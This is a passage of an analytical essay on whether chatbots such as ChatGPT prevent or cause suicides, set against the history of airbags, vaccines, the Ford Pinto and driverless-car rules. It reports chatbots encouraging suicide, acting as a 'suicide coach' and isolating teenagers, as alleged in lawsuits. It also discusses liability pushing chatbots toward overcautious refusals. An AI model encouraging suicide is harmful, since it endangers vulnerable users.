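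But the study had no comparison group, and people who had given up on Replika, or had died, could not take part. If 3% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were alive because of it, ChatGPT would have saved 24 million people, 33 times the number who die by suicide in a year. Many people who sincerely say a chatbot helped them avoid suicide would therefore have survived without it. The result also applies poorly to ChatGPT, since Replika is a different kind of product and the data are several years old. Nor does the result account for the harm Replika has done. Campbell describes a 2020 case in which it advised a user to die by suicide within minutes of starting a conversation.

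Two other surveys were broader. In one, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those users found the advice helpful. In the other, which Freedenthal reports, almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis had confided in a general chatbot. Two-thirds said it had improved their wellbeing, and only 2.9% said it had not. Both surveys are about the kind of chatbot at issue, but Freedenthal warns that the second sample wasn't random. A reply can also feel helpful because it agrees with the user, which is dangerous when the user believes they are worthless or a burden on others.

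### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers have supplied the missing comparison group by running randomised trials of chatbots built for therapy. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned 70 students either to Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or to an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen among the students assigned to Woebot but not among those assigned to the e-book.

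In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies as ChatGPT does. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access to Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, much more than in those who waited.

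These trials are good evidence that conversation with software can relieve depression, which makes it plausible that chatbots prevent some suicides, but they can't establish that general chatbots do. Therabot's developers trained it on conversations written for therapy, and staff checked what it wrote to participants, which nobody does for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. The trials were also far too small to measure an effect on suicide. Even if the Therabot participants had ten times the world's average risk, we would expect only about 0.03 suicides among 210 people in eight weeks.

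Campbell's own study tested general chatbots, but measured their answers rather than their effects on people. In spring 2023 the researchers sent five messages to three chatbots, posing as someone with a suicidal friend. They repeated this in summer 2024 with more chatbots and two extra messages. Two trained school counsellors judged the answers. In the first round, only Microsoft's chatbot gave the number 988, which people in the United States can call or text at any hour if they are thinking about suicide. In the second round, the answers were fuller and emphasised 988 more.

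A few messages about a friend are an easy test, though. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards need to be more reliable in long conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* also says that it has let through content it should have blocked, usually because its detector rated the content as less serious than it was. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) was reporting that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations involving suicide and self-harm. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. Either would probably be good for users, but neither measures how many lives were saved.

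### Would liability make chatbots worse?

Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, argue that holding companies liable for suicides would worsen the net effect of chatbots on people in crisis, though they don't claim to know what that effect is. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, some because they fear that somebody will call the police or that they will lose their job for getting treatment. Such people may speak more openly to a chatbot. If a company is liable whenever a conversation is later linked to a suicide, its safest course is to repeat the 988 number at the first mention of distress, or to end the conversation. Some users would feel ashamed or rejected and stop talking.

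Miers and Yeh think this is already a risk under a new California law, which requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users before their chatbots discuss mental health. A New York bill would go further and bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. Miers and Yeh suggest lawmakers consider a liability shield like Section 230, the American law that largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

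Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a court ruling from before Section 230 that exposed online services to more liability if they moderated users' posts than if they did nothing. A company that tries to detect suicidal users could face the same problem, because every attempt creates a record of what it noticed and missed.

Like the claim that large awards against Tesla lead to more deaths, this argument needs evidence that liability discourages more good design than bad, and neither article estimates the effect. OpenAI's actions after the first lawsuit fit both sides. It retrained its model with help from more than 170 clinicians, and in one example it published, ChatGPT gives a frightened user the 988 number and then offers to keep talking. But Freedenthal reports that Altman also promised to train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with anyone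 under 18, even in fiction. This restriction is much closer to what Miers and Yeh fear, and it worries Freedenthal too.

The comparison with Section 230 is also imperfect, because that law protects a website from liability for other people's words, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. A court could also choose something between full immunity and liability for every suicide. Freedenthal would expect chatbots never to encourage suicide, but wouldn't expect them to prevent every one. About 10% of Americans who die by suicide, almost 5,000 people a year, have seen a mental health professional in the week before, and those deaths alone don't show that the professional did something wrong. A rule that punished encouragement, but not failure to prevent a death, would allow companies to let their chatbots keep talking to people in distress.

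Miers and Yeh accept that people in acute crisis need traditional care and crisis lines. Their case for chatbots is mostly about people who are anxious, lonely or depressed. A company could therefore keep much of the benefit they describe while handling the most dangerous conversations very differently.

### The conversations in the lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in spring 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They say ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and cut him off from the people he loved (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

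OpenAI answered the family's complaint in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for several years before he used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports the company's further claim that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted his chats selectively.

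Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. ChatGPT may have urged Adam to seek help a hundred times and also written things that made him less likely to do it. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because many good replies don't make up for a seriously harmful one. His earlier difficulties could mean that he would have died anyway, or that he was the kind of user for whom a bad reply was most dangerous.

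Mathias Habib's family describes a very different case. He was 15, lived in Lebanon and had no history of mental illness, according to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing his father. The complaint says that over about three months of philosophical conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" in three sessions. A detector that looks for explicit signs of suicidal planning might miss much of a conversation like that.

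Transcripts can prove that a chatbot wrote something no competent helper would write, and a family may need little more to show that the product was badly designed. It is harder to establish whether the person would otherwise have lived. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that about half of people who die by suicide had denied any such intention in the preceding week or month, and that experienced psychiatrists often fail to predict a patient's death. It concludes that we should be wary of saying a chatbot caused a suicide. That caution is reasonable, and the same limits on our understanding of suicide should make us equally wary of the claim that Replika prevented thirty deaths.

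Transcripts and testimonies also can't show how many people chatbots harm or save, because of how they reach the public. Families sue when they find something alarming in the chats, and users write grateful essays when they feel that a chatbot saved them. By December 2025, Freedenthal had found 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023. Every row of the table above would include some families with alarming transcripts and some grateful survivors.

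Chatbots differ from cars in one way that matters for premise 2, the claim that being identified gives a victim no extra weight. Like a crash victim, a suicidal user is unknown at the time of release, but the company's detector may flag that user's account while there is still time to help. OpenAI now keeps short notes on earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. Under Frick's test, each action must be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. Once an account is flagged, the company would have to justify to that user how its system treats them, and the good prospects of its other users would not be enough to do so.

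### A study that could measure the effect

OpenAI could learn a lot from an experiment on its own users. It could ask adults in advance whether they would take part in research. If those who agreed later showed signs of suicidal intent, OpenAI would randomly assign them to either the current version of ChatGPT or one expected to be safer, such as one that offers to bring a trained person into the conversation. Independent researchers would follow both groups for a year through hospital and death records and publish the results whatever they were.

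The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the participants have ten times the world's average suicide risk, or about 90 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and the new version prevents a fifth of those deaths. Researchers would need about 390,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. If they counted suicide attempts instead, and 2% of participants made one each year, they would need about 17,500 in each group. Few companies could recruit that many people at risk, but OpenAI estimates that over a million use its chatbot each week. Getting consent and matching records across countries would be harder than finding participants.

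An experiment like this compares two chatbots, so it bears on premise 4, that a positive balance is enough. If the second version saved more people, ChatGPT could have saved lives on balance and still been worse than it needed to be. Testing premise 1 requires a group without a chatbot. Researchers could, for example, offer supervised access to a random half of the people on a therapy waiting list and compare them with the other half. Even then, the result would apply only to people who would otherwise be waiting, since a chatbot may be better than no conversation but worse for a teenager who would have called a friend instead.

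A one-day worldwide ChatGPT outage would be a natural experiment, but it would be too short to reveal a 10% effect on users' suicide risk. About 2,000 people die by suicide each day, and by Altman's assumption 200 of them use ChatGPT. If it raised or lowered their risk by 10%, the outage would change the day's total by about 20, while chance alone typically moves that total by about 45. Researchers would need around 40 full days of outage to detect the effect, and many users would switch to another chatbot.

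### What courts and authorities have done

Courts have so far ruled on whether families may bring these cases, but not on whether a chatbot caused a death. The first important ruling came in May 2025, in a suit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. The company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let most of the claims go ahead. Bloomberg Law reported that the judge had rejected the free speech argument. The National Law Review describes a narrower ruling, in which the company could rely on its users' rights but the court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

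In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, both of which Garcia had sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. Her case therefore ended without a finding on who was at fault or what the chatbot had done.

In November 2025, seven more suits against OpenAI followed the Raines'. They allege that the company rushed out its GPT-4o model and limited safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases coordinated, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. The cases are now titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but it is not a ruling on who should win.

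A federal judge has also refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit while the California cases continue. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes the reasoning that a company's duty to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others. A court following that reasoning would ask what OpenAI knew about each danger, and a good overall record would not settle the question.

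State governments have mostly accused OpenAI of deception. Florida sued in June 2026, and on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies their main charge as OpenAI making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. The states' examples include conversations that encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it, dangerous medical advice and support for users' delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Proof that ChatGPT saves lives on balance would not answer the main charge, because a company can exaggerate the safety of a product that does more good than harm.

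The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began its own inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children and teenagers. The agency can demand such information without accusing a company of breaking the law. The answers could supply some of the missing evidence, if the companies have been collecting it.

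### Has any company pleaded net benefit?

No defendant in these cases is reported to have argued that a chatbot prevents more suicides than it causes. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free speech defence in that suit, which the widow of one victim disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

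A company has good reasons to avoid the net harm reduction argument in court. It would have to admit that its product causes some deaths and then prove that it prevents more, which nobody has the evidence to do. It would also invite the families' lawyers to ask for everything the company knows about what happens to suicidal users. The usual legal tests for a defective product depend mainly on whether the design could have been safer.

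OpenAI comes closer to making the argument in public. It opens *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) with the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week to improve their lives, then turns to the lawsuits and asks readers to reserve judgment. Altman went further in a reply to Elon Musk, who had responded to a post linking ChatGPT to nine deaths by telling people not to let their loved ones use it. Altman said OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while making sure its safeguards "still allow all of our users to benefit from our tools".

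Altman also brought up the deaths linked to Tesla's driving software, which he called "far from safe". Musk defends that software by citing the number of lives it could save, but he judged ChatGPT by the deaths attributed to it, and Altman judged Tesla the same way.

Landymore, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, thought Altman's reply almost dismissed the deaths as an inevitable result of the product's popularity. Some deaths are inevitable among so many users, as Altman's own figure of 1,500 illustrates, but it isn't inevitable that a chatbot will encourage any of them.

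Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, has answered the claim of overall benefit more directly. He accepts that AI is good for humanity and expects it to help cure cancer, but he says "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old" and asks what the purpose of talking to children is. His objection, like the one about Autopilot on county roads, is that a product's total benefit can't justify a use that contributes little to it. OpenAI could reply that chatbots help many teenagers who would otherwise tell nobody, and the survey in which 92% of young users found the advice helpful offers some support for this. But to show that teenagers are safer with ChatGPT than without it, the company would need figures on what happens to them, separate from those for its 900 million users.

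## Earlier products that saved some people and harmed others

American road safety officials in the 1990s did have separate figures for children when they had to decide what to do about airbags.

### Airbags

An airbag has to inflate before the person in the seat hits the dashboard, so it bursts out with great force. It can cushion someone sitting ten inches away but deliver a fatal blow to the head or neck of someone within two or three inches of the cover. By November 1, 1997, airbags had saved about 2,620 people in the United States and killed 87, according to *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), a rule from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Most of the 87 were in cars travelling at less than 15 miles an hour, and the agency believed that all of them would have lived without an airbag in front of them.

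| | Saved | Killed | Saved for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 2,287 | 35 | 65 |
| Passengers | 332 | 52 | 6 |
| Total | about 2,620 | 87 | 30 |

The number of lives saved is an estimate based on comparing front-seat deaths in cars with and without airbags, while investigators confirmed the 87 deaths one by one. The two totals are so far apart that premise 1, that the release lowers total harm, was hardly in doubt.

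Of the 52 passengers who died, 49 were children, which the total does not show. NHTSA's *Airbag Deactivation Information* breaks down earlier figures, from November 1996, by passenger age. Airbags had saved a net 164 passengers aged 13 or older. They had killed 31 younger children, and nobody knew whether they had saved any. On those figures, passenger airbags transferred risk from adults to children, much like the vehicles Koopman and Widen imagine that harm only children at school buses. But most of the children seated in front of airbags would have been safe in the back seat, with a belt or a child seat.

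NHTSA kept the requirement. Congress had written it into law in 1991, so the agency couldn't have dropped it alone. But it also argued that the deaths happened because nearly all airbags inflated with the same force in every crash, and that they weren't inherent in airbags. NHTSA's rules had long allowed gentler designs, and General Motors had put two-stage inflators in about 10,000 cars in the 1970s. Joan Claybrook, the president of Public Citizen, a consumer group that strongly supported airbags, blamed manufacturers that had chosen airbags "with serious design flaws" (*Statement on NHTSA’s AirBag Rule*, 1997).

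The agency had some responsibility too. It had warned parents about baby seats and airbags in 1991, but the number of children killed rose from 1 in 1993 to 22 in 1996 before it made most of these changes:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | New warning labels in cars and on rear-facing baby seats |
| March 1997 | An easier crash test, so that makers could quickly reduce the force of airbags |
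| November 1997 | On-off switches for people at particular risk |
| May 2000 | A requirement for advanced airbags, which makers had to fit in all new cars by September 2007 |

The old airbag test was probably part of the problem if makers needed an easier one before they could quickly weaken their airbags. It used a dummy the size of an average man. The 2000 rule added new dummies, including some representing small women and children.

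To address public fear of airbags, NHTSA proposed in January 1997 to let any owner have one disconnected. The final rule allowed only a switch to turn the airbag off, and only if the owner certified that someone using the car belonged to a risk group, such as people who couldn't avoid sitting very close to the airbag. This let people at raised risk protect themselves without encouraging everyone else, who would have been less safe without an airbag, to turn theirs off.

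Airbags had saved 27,022 people by July 2008 and killed more than 290 since 1990, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. The agency confirmed only one airbag death in 2008, and by the end of that year it knew of no child killed by an airbag in any car from model year 2004 or later. The decline in deaths came partly from better airbags and partly from parents changing where their children sat. The share of parents who thought a child of eight or under was safe in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002.

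Some people thought the agency had gone too far to prevent airbag deaths. The 2000 rule left out a 30-mile-an-hour crash test that officials had planned to bring back. Public Citizen suspected that the White House feared a political backlash from more airbag deaths, and accused the government of having "signed death warrants for thousands of people" who would die in faster crashes. Schelling made the same complaint about donors. Airbag deaths later fell, but that doesn't show the complaint was wrong, because the count excludes people a stronger standard might have saved.

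### The withdrawal of RotaShield

American authorities made a different choice about RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Regulators licensed it on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage that occurs when the bowel folds in on itself (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*). The CDC recommended pausing vaccination that month. Waiting carried little risk, since the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country (CDC, 1999).

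Two investigations found that the RotaShield vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. In October 1999 the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* estimates that rotavirus was killing 20 to 40 American children a year and putting more than 50,000 in hospital. In trials, the vaccine prevented almost all hospital stays for rotavirus. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million children born in the United States each year would have caused 400 to 800 extra bowel blockages. Nearly all infants with a blockage recover if they are treated promptly. Even if one in a hundred died, the blockages would have killed 4 to 8 infants a year, fewer than rotavirus was killing.

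So the vaccine would probably have reduced total harm even in the United States. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives two reasons for withdrawing it anyway. Intussusception is serious, and people believed that giving sick children fluids by mouth could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. The 50,000 hospital stays suggest that this belief was too optimistic about how children would fare without the vaccine. The advisers may also have given extra weight to harm that a vaccine does to a healthy infant, or worried that parents would lose trust in other vaccines.

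The case for keeping RotaShield was much stronger in poor countries, where fewer sick children could get treatment. If rotavirus kills 400 of every 100,000 infants in such a country and the vaccine prevents half of those deaths, vaccinating 100,000 infants would save 200 of them and cause 10 to 20 bowel blockages. Even if no surgeon was available and every blockage was fatal, the vaccine would save at least ten times as many infants as it killed.

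The CDC's advisers accepted that their decision might not suit places with more disease. But a health minister there would have had trouble explaining why local children should get a vaccine that the United States had withdrawn as too dangerous. American regulators didn't license another rotavirus vaccine until 2006. How many people died because of the withdrawal depends on how many doses of RotaShield would have reached poor countries in those years, and new vaccines often arrived there late.

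### Trials before a medicine goes on sale

RotaShield's trials had shown a possible sign of the problem. In 27 trials of several similar rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. At a rate of one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, we would expect only one or two extra cases in trials of that size.

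Any trial can miss a rare side effect. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people can miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. The two vaccines that replaced RotaShield were each tested in a trial of more than 60,000 infants, because regulators by then knew which side effect to look for.

Since 1962, American law has required proof that a new drug works, normally from trials with a comparison group. A company usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how strong the evidence of benefit is and whether doctors can manage the risks. They accept more risk when patients are very ill and have no good alternative. In 1989,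 for example, the FDA approved clozapine, which can fatally weaken the immune system, for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs hadn't helped. The agency required regular blood tests so that doctors could stop the drug in time.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, so a benefit to one group of patients doesn't justify selling the drug for another. By that standard, the trials of therapy chatbots are evidence in favour of those products but not ChatGPT, and a benefit to adults would not be enough to justify offering a chatbot to children.

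### Compensation for vaccine injuries

Even a well-tested vaccine will injure a few people. In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Some manufacturers stopped making it, and officials feared a shortage. Congress responded by passing the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986.

Under the act, a family can claim compensation from a public fund without showing that anyone was at fault. If the child's injury is on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the awards, so the people who benefit bear the cost. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose a similar arrangement for driverless cars.

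In return, the act limits families to $250,000 for a death and requires them to go through the scheme before they can sue a manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that families who then sue can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The plaintiffs in the Autopilot case relied on that kind of argument.

The act also requires doctors to tell parents about the risks and to report certain injuries. The national reporting system that grew out of this duty picked up the first RotaShield cases. Manufacturers thus received their protection in a law that also created a fund and required reporting. The liability shield that Miers and Yeh suggest for chatbots would copy the protection, but a fair version of the 1986 act would need the fund and the reporting too. It would also need a way to decide which deaths a chatbot had caused, and there is no accepted list of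 chatbot injuries to start from.

### What Ford's memo compared

Without a special scheme, injured people have to sue. The best-known American case involves the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of delaying cheap improvements for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis had shown they wouldn't be profitable.

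The magazine also printed the central table of a Ford memo, which Mother Jones (1977) reproduces:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

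A table in Ford's memo put the cost of reducing fuel leaks in rollovers at $11 per vehicle and the benefit at about $4. It did not cover rear-end collisions, and its 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry. *Cost-benefit analysis* (Oxford University Press) notes that Ford sent the memo to NHTSA to argue against a proposed safety standard. The value of $200,000 for a life came from NHTSA's own work. So the memo isn't evidence that Ford calculated what it would pay the families of people who burned to death in Pintos and decided that paying was cheaper.

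*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures that the legal scholar Gary Schwartz collected in 1991. The Ford Pinto's overall death rate was about 9% below the average for cars of its size in 1975, and 5% below it in 1976. But a later comparison, for 1975 to 1980, put its rate of deaths in rear-end fires about 22% above that of similar cars. In 1978 NHTSA made an initial finding that the fuel system was defective, although the car met the federal standards of its time, and Ford recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The Pinto could be safer than its rivals overall and still have a defect that Ford had to repair. Regulators have used the same kind of reasoning in recalls of automated driving systems.

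### How jurors treat companies that weigh lives against costs

In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy severely burned in a Pinto, though the judge cut this to $3.5 million. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, describes a later case in which six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan came open in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for new tools and 50 cents a vehicle. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, instead of comparing the total cost across all vehicles with the number of deaths the change would prevent.

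Viscusi asked almost 500 adults who were eligible for jury service to read about a car accident. The descriptions differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Companies that had done a sound analysis were no less likely to face punitive damages. If the company had put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, people set higher penalties, apparently because they started from that value and went above it. In another of his experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages*, the size of the award depended on how the company presented its analysis.

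If these results carry over to real trials, they give companies a reason not to study dangers, since a jury could later read what the company wrote about them. General Motors told its staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports, and for years it failed to tell regulators about a faulty ignition switch that it later linked to 124 deaths. Fear of juries may be one reason for this conduct, though it doesn't excuse it.

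But the participants answered alone after reading a short description, while real jurors hear both sides and discuss the case. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the results unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that related research by Viscusi and Reid Hastie was too weak to justify changing the role of juries. It is also reasonable to judge a company more harshly if it knew about a danger and did nothing.

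These companies were also weighing lives against money, whereas a developer that uses the net harm reduction argument is weighing them against other lives. Jurors may be more sympathetic to a carmaker that rejected a change because it would have killed more people than it saved, rather than because it was too expensive.

### The rights of statistical people

The jurors may have been objecting to the kind of reasoning that law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticizes in *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), rather than to bad arithmetic. She argues that cost-benefit analysis lets one person kill another whenever preventing the death would cost too much. We would never accept this justification from a murderer who valued a killing at more than the official price of a life. Heinzerling thinks regulators accept it because they call the victims "statistical".

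She describes two disadvantages of being a statistical person. Officials put a price on the person's life before death, and that price can depend on age, health or wealth. Setting a price in advance can mean deciding to let the death happen. A court that awards damages also puts a price on a death, but it does so afterward, when the alternative is to give the family nothing.

Heinzerling also doubts that people care more about identified victims. When somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, Americans were alarmed even though nobody knew who would swallow them. Yet people walk past homeless strangers whose faces they can see. Heinzerling suspects that we help people we identify *with*, which would make it easy to neglect people who are poor or unlike us. Almost any danger can seem statistical if we describe it broadly enough. If the evidence for a risk is uncertain, she thinks we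 should adjust the estimated probability, not the value of the life.

Her argument supports premise 2 of a developer's case, because people have the same right not to be harmed whether or not anyone knows their names. But it casts doubt on premise 3, that preventing harm to some people may offset harm to others, because other people's gains can't simply cancel a person's right not to be harmed.

A right against every small risk would be too strict, because it would forbid driving. Refusing to put a price on lives can also lead regulators to give them too little weight. In 1982 the American workplace safety agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only lost earnings and medical bills when it assessed a rule on labelling dangerous chemicals. The rule appeared to cost more than it was worth, and the White House budget office rejected it. After a new analysis valued each life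 at $3 million, the government approved the rule.

Ford's memo has a similar weakness. By its figures, the change was worth making if a life was valued at more than about $690,000. Heinzerling reports that three federal agencies were using values between $2.5 million and $5.8 million by the end of the 1990s. Even after allowing for inflation, the change would have been worth making at any of those values.

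### Tests for a defective design

Many American courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law, and ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, the test that came up in the Autopilot case. American courts mostly avoid asking what a life is worth in general.

Suppose a gentler airbag would have spared 80 of the people whom airbags killed, but would have failed to save 30 people whom the existing airbag saved in faster crashes. A court would count those 30 deaths against the gentler design, along with any extra cost. It wouldn't count the thousands of people whom either airbag would have saved, because their survival doesn't depend on the choice between the two.

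State courts differ on who has to prove whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Schwartz thought this decision encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, even though juries seemed to punish them for doing so.

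The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied noncommercially. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its sale and the needs of the people it is meant for. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its own update or by its failure to supply a security update.

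The directive also helps claimants who can't find out how a complex system works. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The harm covered can include medically recognised psychological injury, which is relevant to chatbots. A company can't defend itself just by showing that its product prevents more injuries than it causes, because people may still be entitled to expect that it won't have a particular fault.

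### What authorities required in return

American authorities kept airbags and withdrew RotaShield, although both probably did more good than harm. One likely reason is that engineers knew why airbags killed people and could make them gentler, while nobody knew how to make RotaShield safe for the infants it harmed. Another may be that American doctors could treat most children with rotavirus, but about a third of Americans didn't wear a seat belt and had little other protection in a crash.

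Where authorities did accept some deaths or injuries, they usually set similar conditions:

| | Airbags | Childhood vaccines | Prescription drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beforehand | Crash tests | Controlled trials | Controlled trials for a particular use |
| Correction of avoidable harm | Gentler designs | Withdrawal and safer replacements | Restricted use or withdrawal |
| Warning | Labels and advice to parents | Information for parents | Labels for doctors and patients |
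| Monitoring | Investigation of individual deaths | Reports of injuries, then wider studies | Reports of side effects and further studies |
| Compensation | Mostly lawsuits | Public fund | Mostly lawsuits |

None of these conditions is enough by itself. Tests before release missed the people who were later harmed, because the airbag dummy was the size of a man and the RotaShield trials were too small. Monitoring found both problems, but it protected people only when somebody acted on the findings. This took less than a year for RotaShield, but for airbags it took until the late 1990s, though NHTSA had confirmed the first death in 1991.

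Authorities have imposed compensation less consistently than any other condition. Parents whose child died after a routine vaccination could claim from a public fund without proving fault, while parents whose child was killed by an airbag generally had to sue the manufacturer. Yet the government had required the airbag, and both products made other people safer.

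## How regulators have answered makers of driverless cars

Airbags and vaccines were in wide use before anyone could count the people they harmed. Regulators wrote many of their rules for driverless cars at an even earlier stage, before the cars had driven far enough for anyone to measure their death rate. They therefore had to decide in advance what a company would gain by proving that its cars were safer overall.

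| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What fewer deaths overall can establish |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules | Advice, since 2017 | A necessary condition for licensing |
| European expert report | Advice, since 2020 | Not enough if any group's risk has risen |
| EU regulation | In force since 2022 | That the risk is not "unreasonable", though the car must also pass specific tests |
| UN regulation | Could take effect in early 2027 | Part of the maker's case for approval |
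| British Act | Not yet in use for approvals | One of two aims |
| American recall law | In force | Very little, if the car has a safety defect |

### Germany's ethics rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission that included a former constitutional judge, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules the following June. The positive risk balance comes from Rule 2. Rule 3 covers the deaths that remain, accepting "technologically unavoidable residual risks" as long as the balance is fundamentally positive.

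The word "unavoidable" in rule 3 limits what a company can excuse. The imaginary taxi service's cars kill 80 people a year, 20 of them because of a fault in detecting cyclists. Average human drivers would kill 120 people over the same distance, so the service meets rule 2. But the company could repair the fault, so rule 3 doesn't cover those 20 deaths. Rule 5 lists other ways to prevent crashes, such as better sensors and keeping the cars to places they can handle. Rule 11 also requires makers to keep monitoring the cars they have sold and to improve them where possible and reasonable.

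Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, which seems to contradict rule 2, because a positive risk balance sets some people's deaths against other people's survival. The commission's answer depends on whether the comparison is made before a crash or during one. In an unavoidable crash, a car's software may not select victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. But "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", since the programmer doesn't know who will be hurt.

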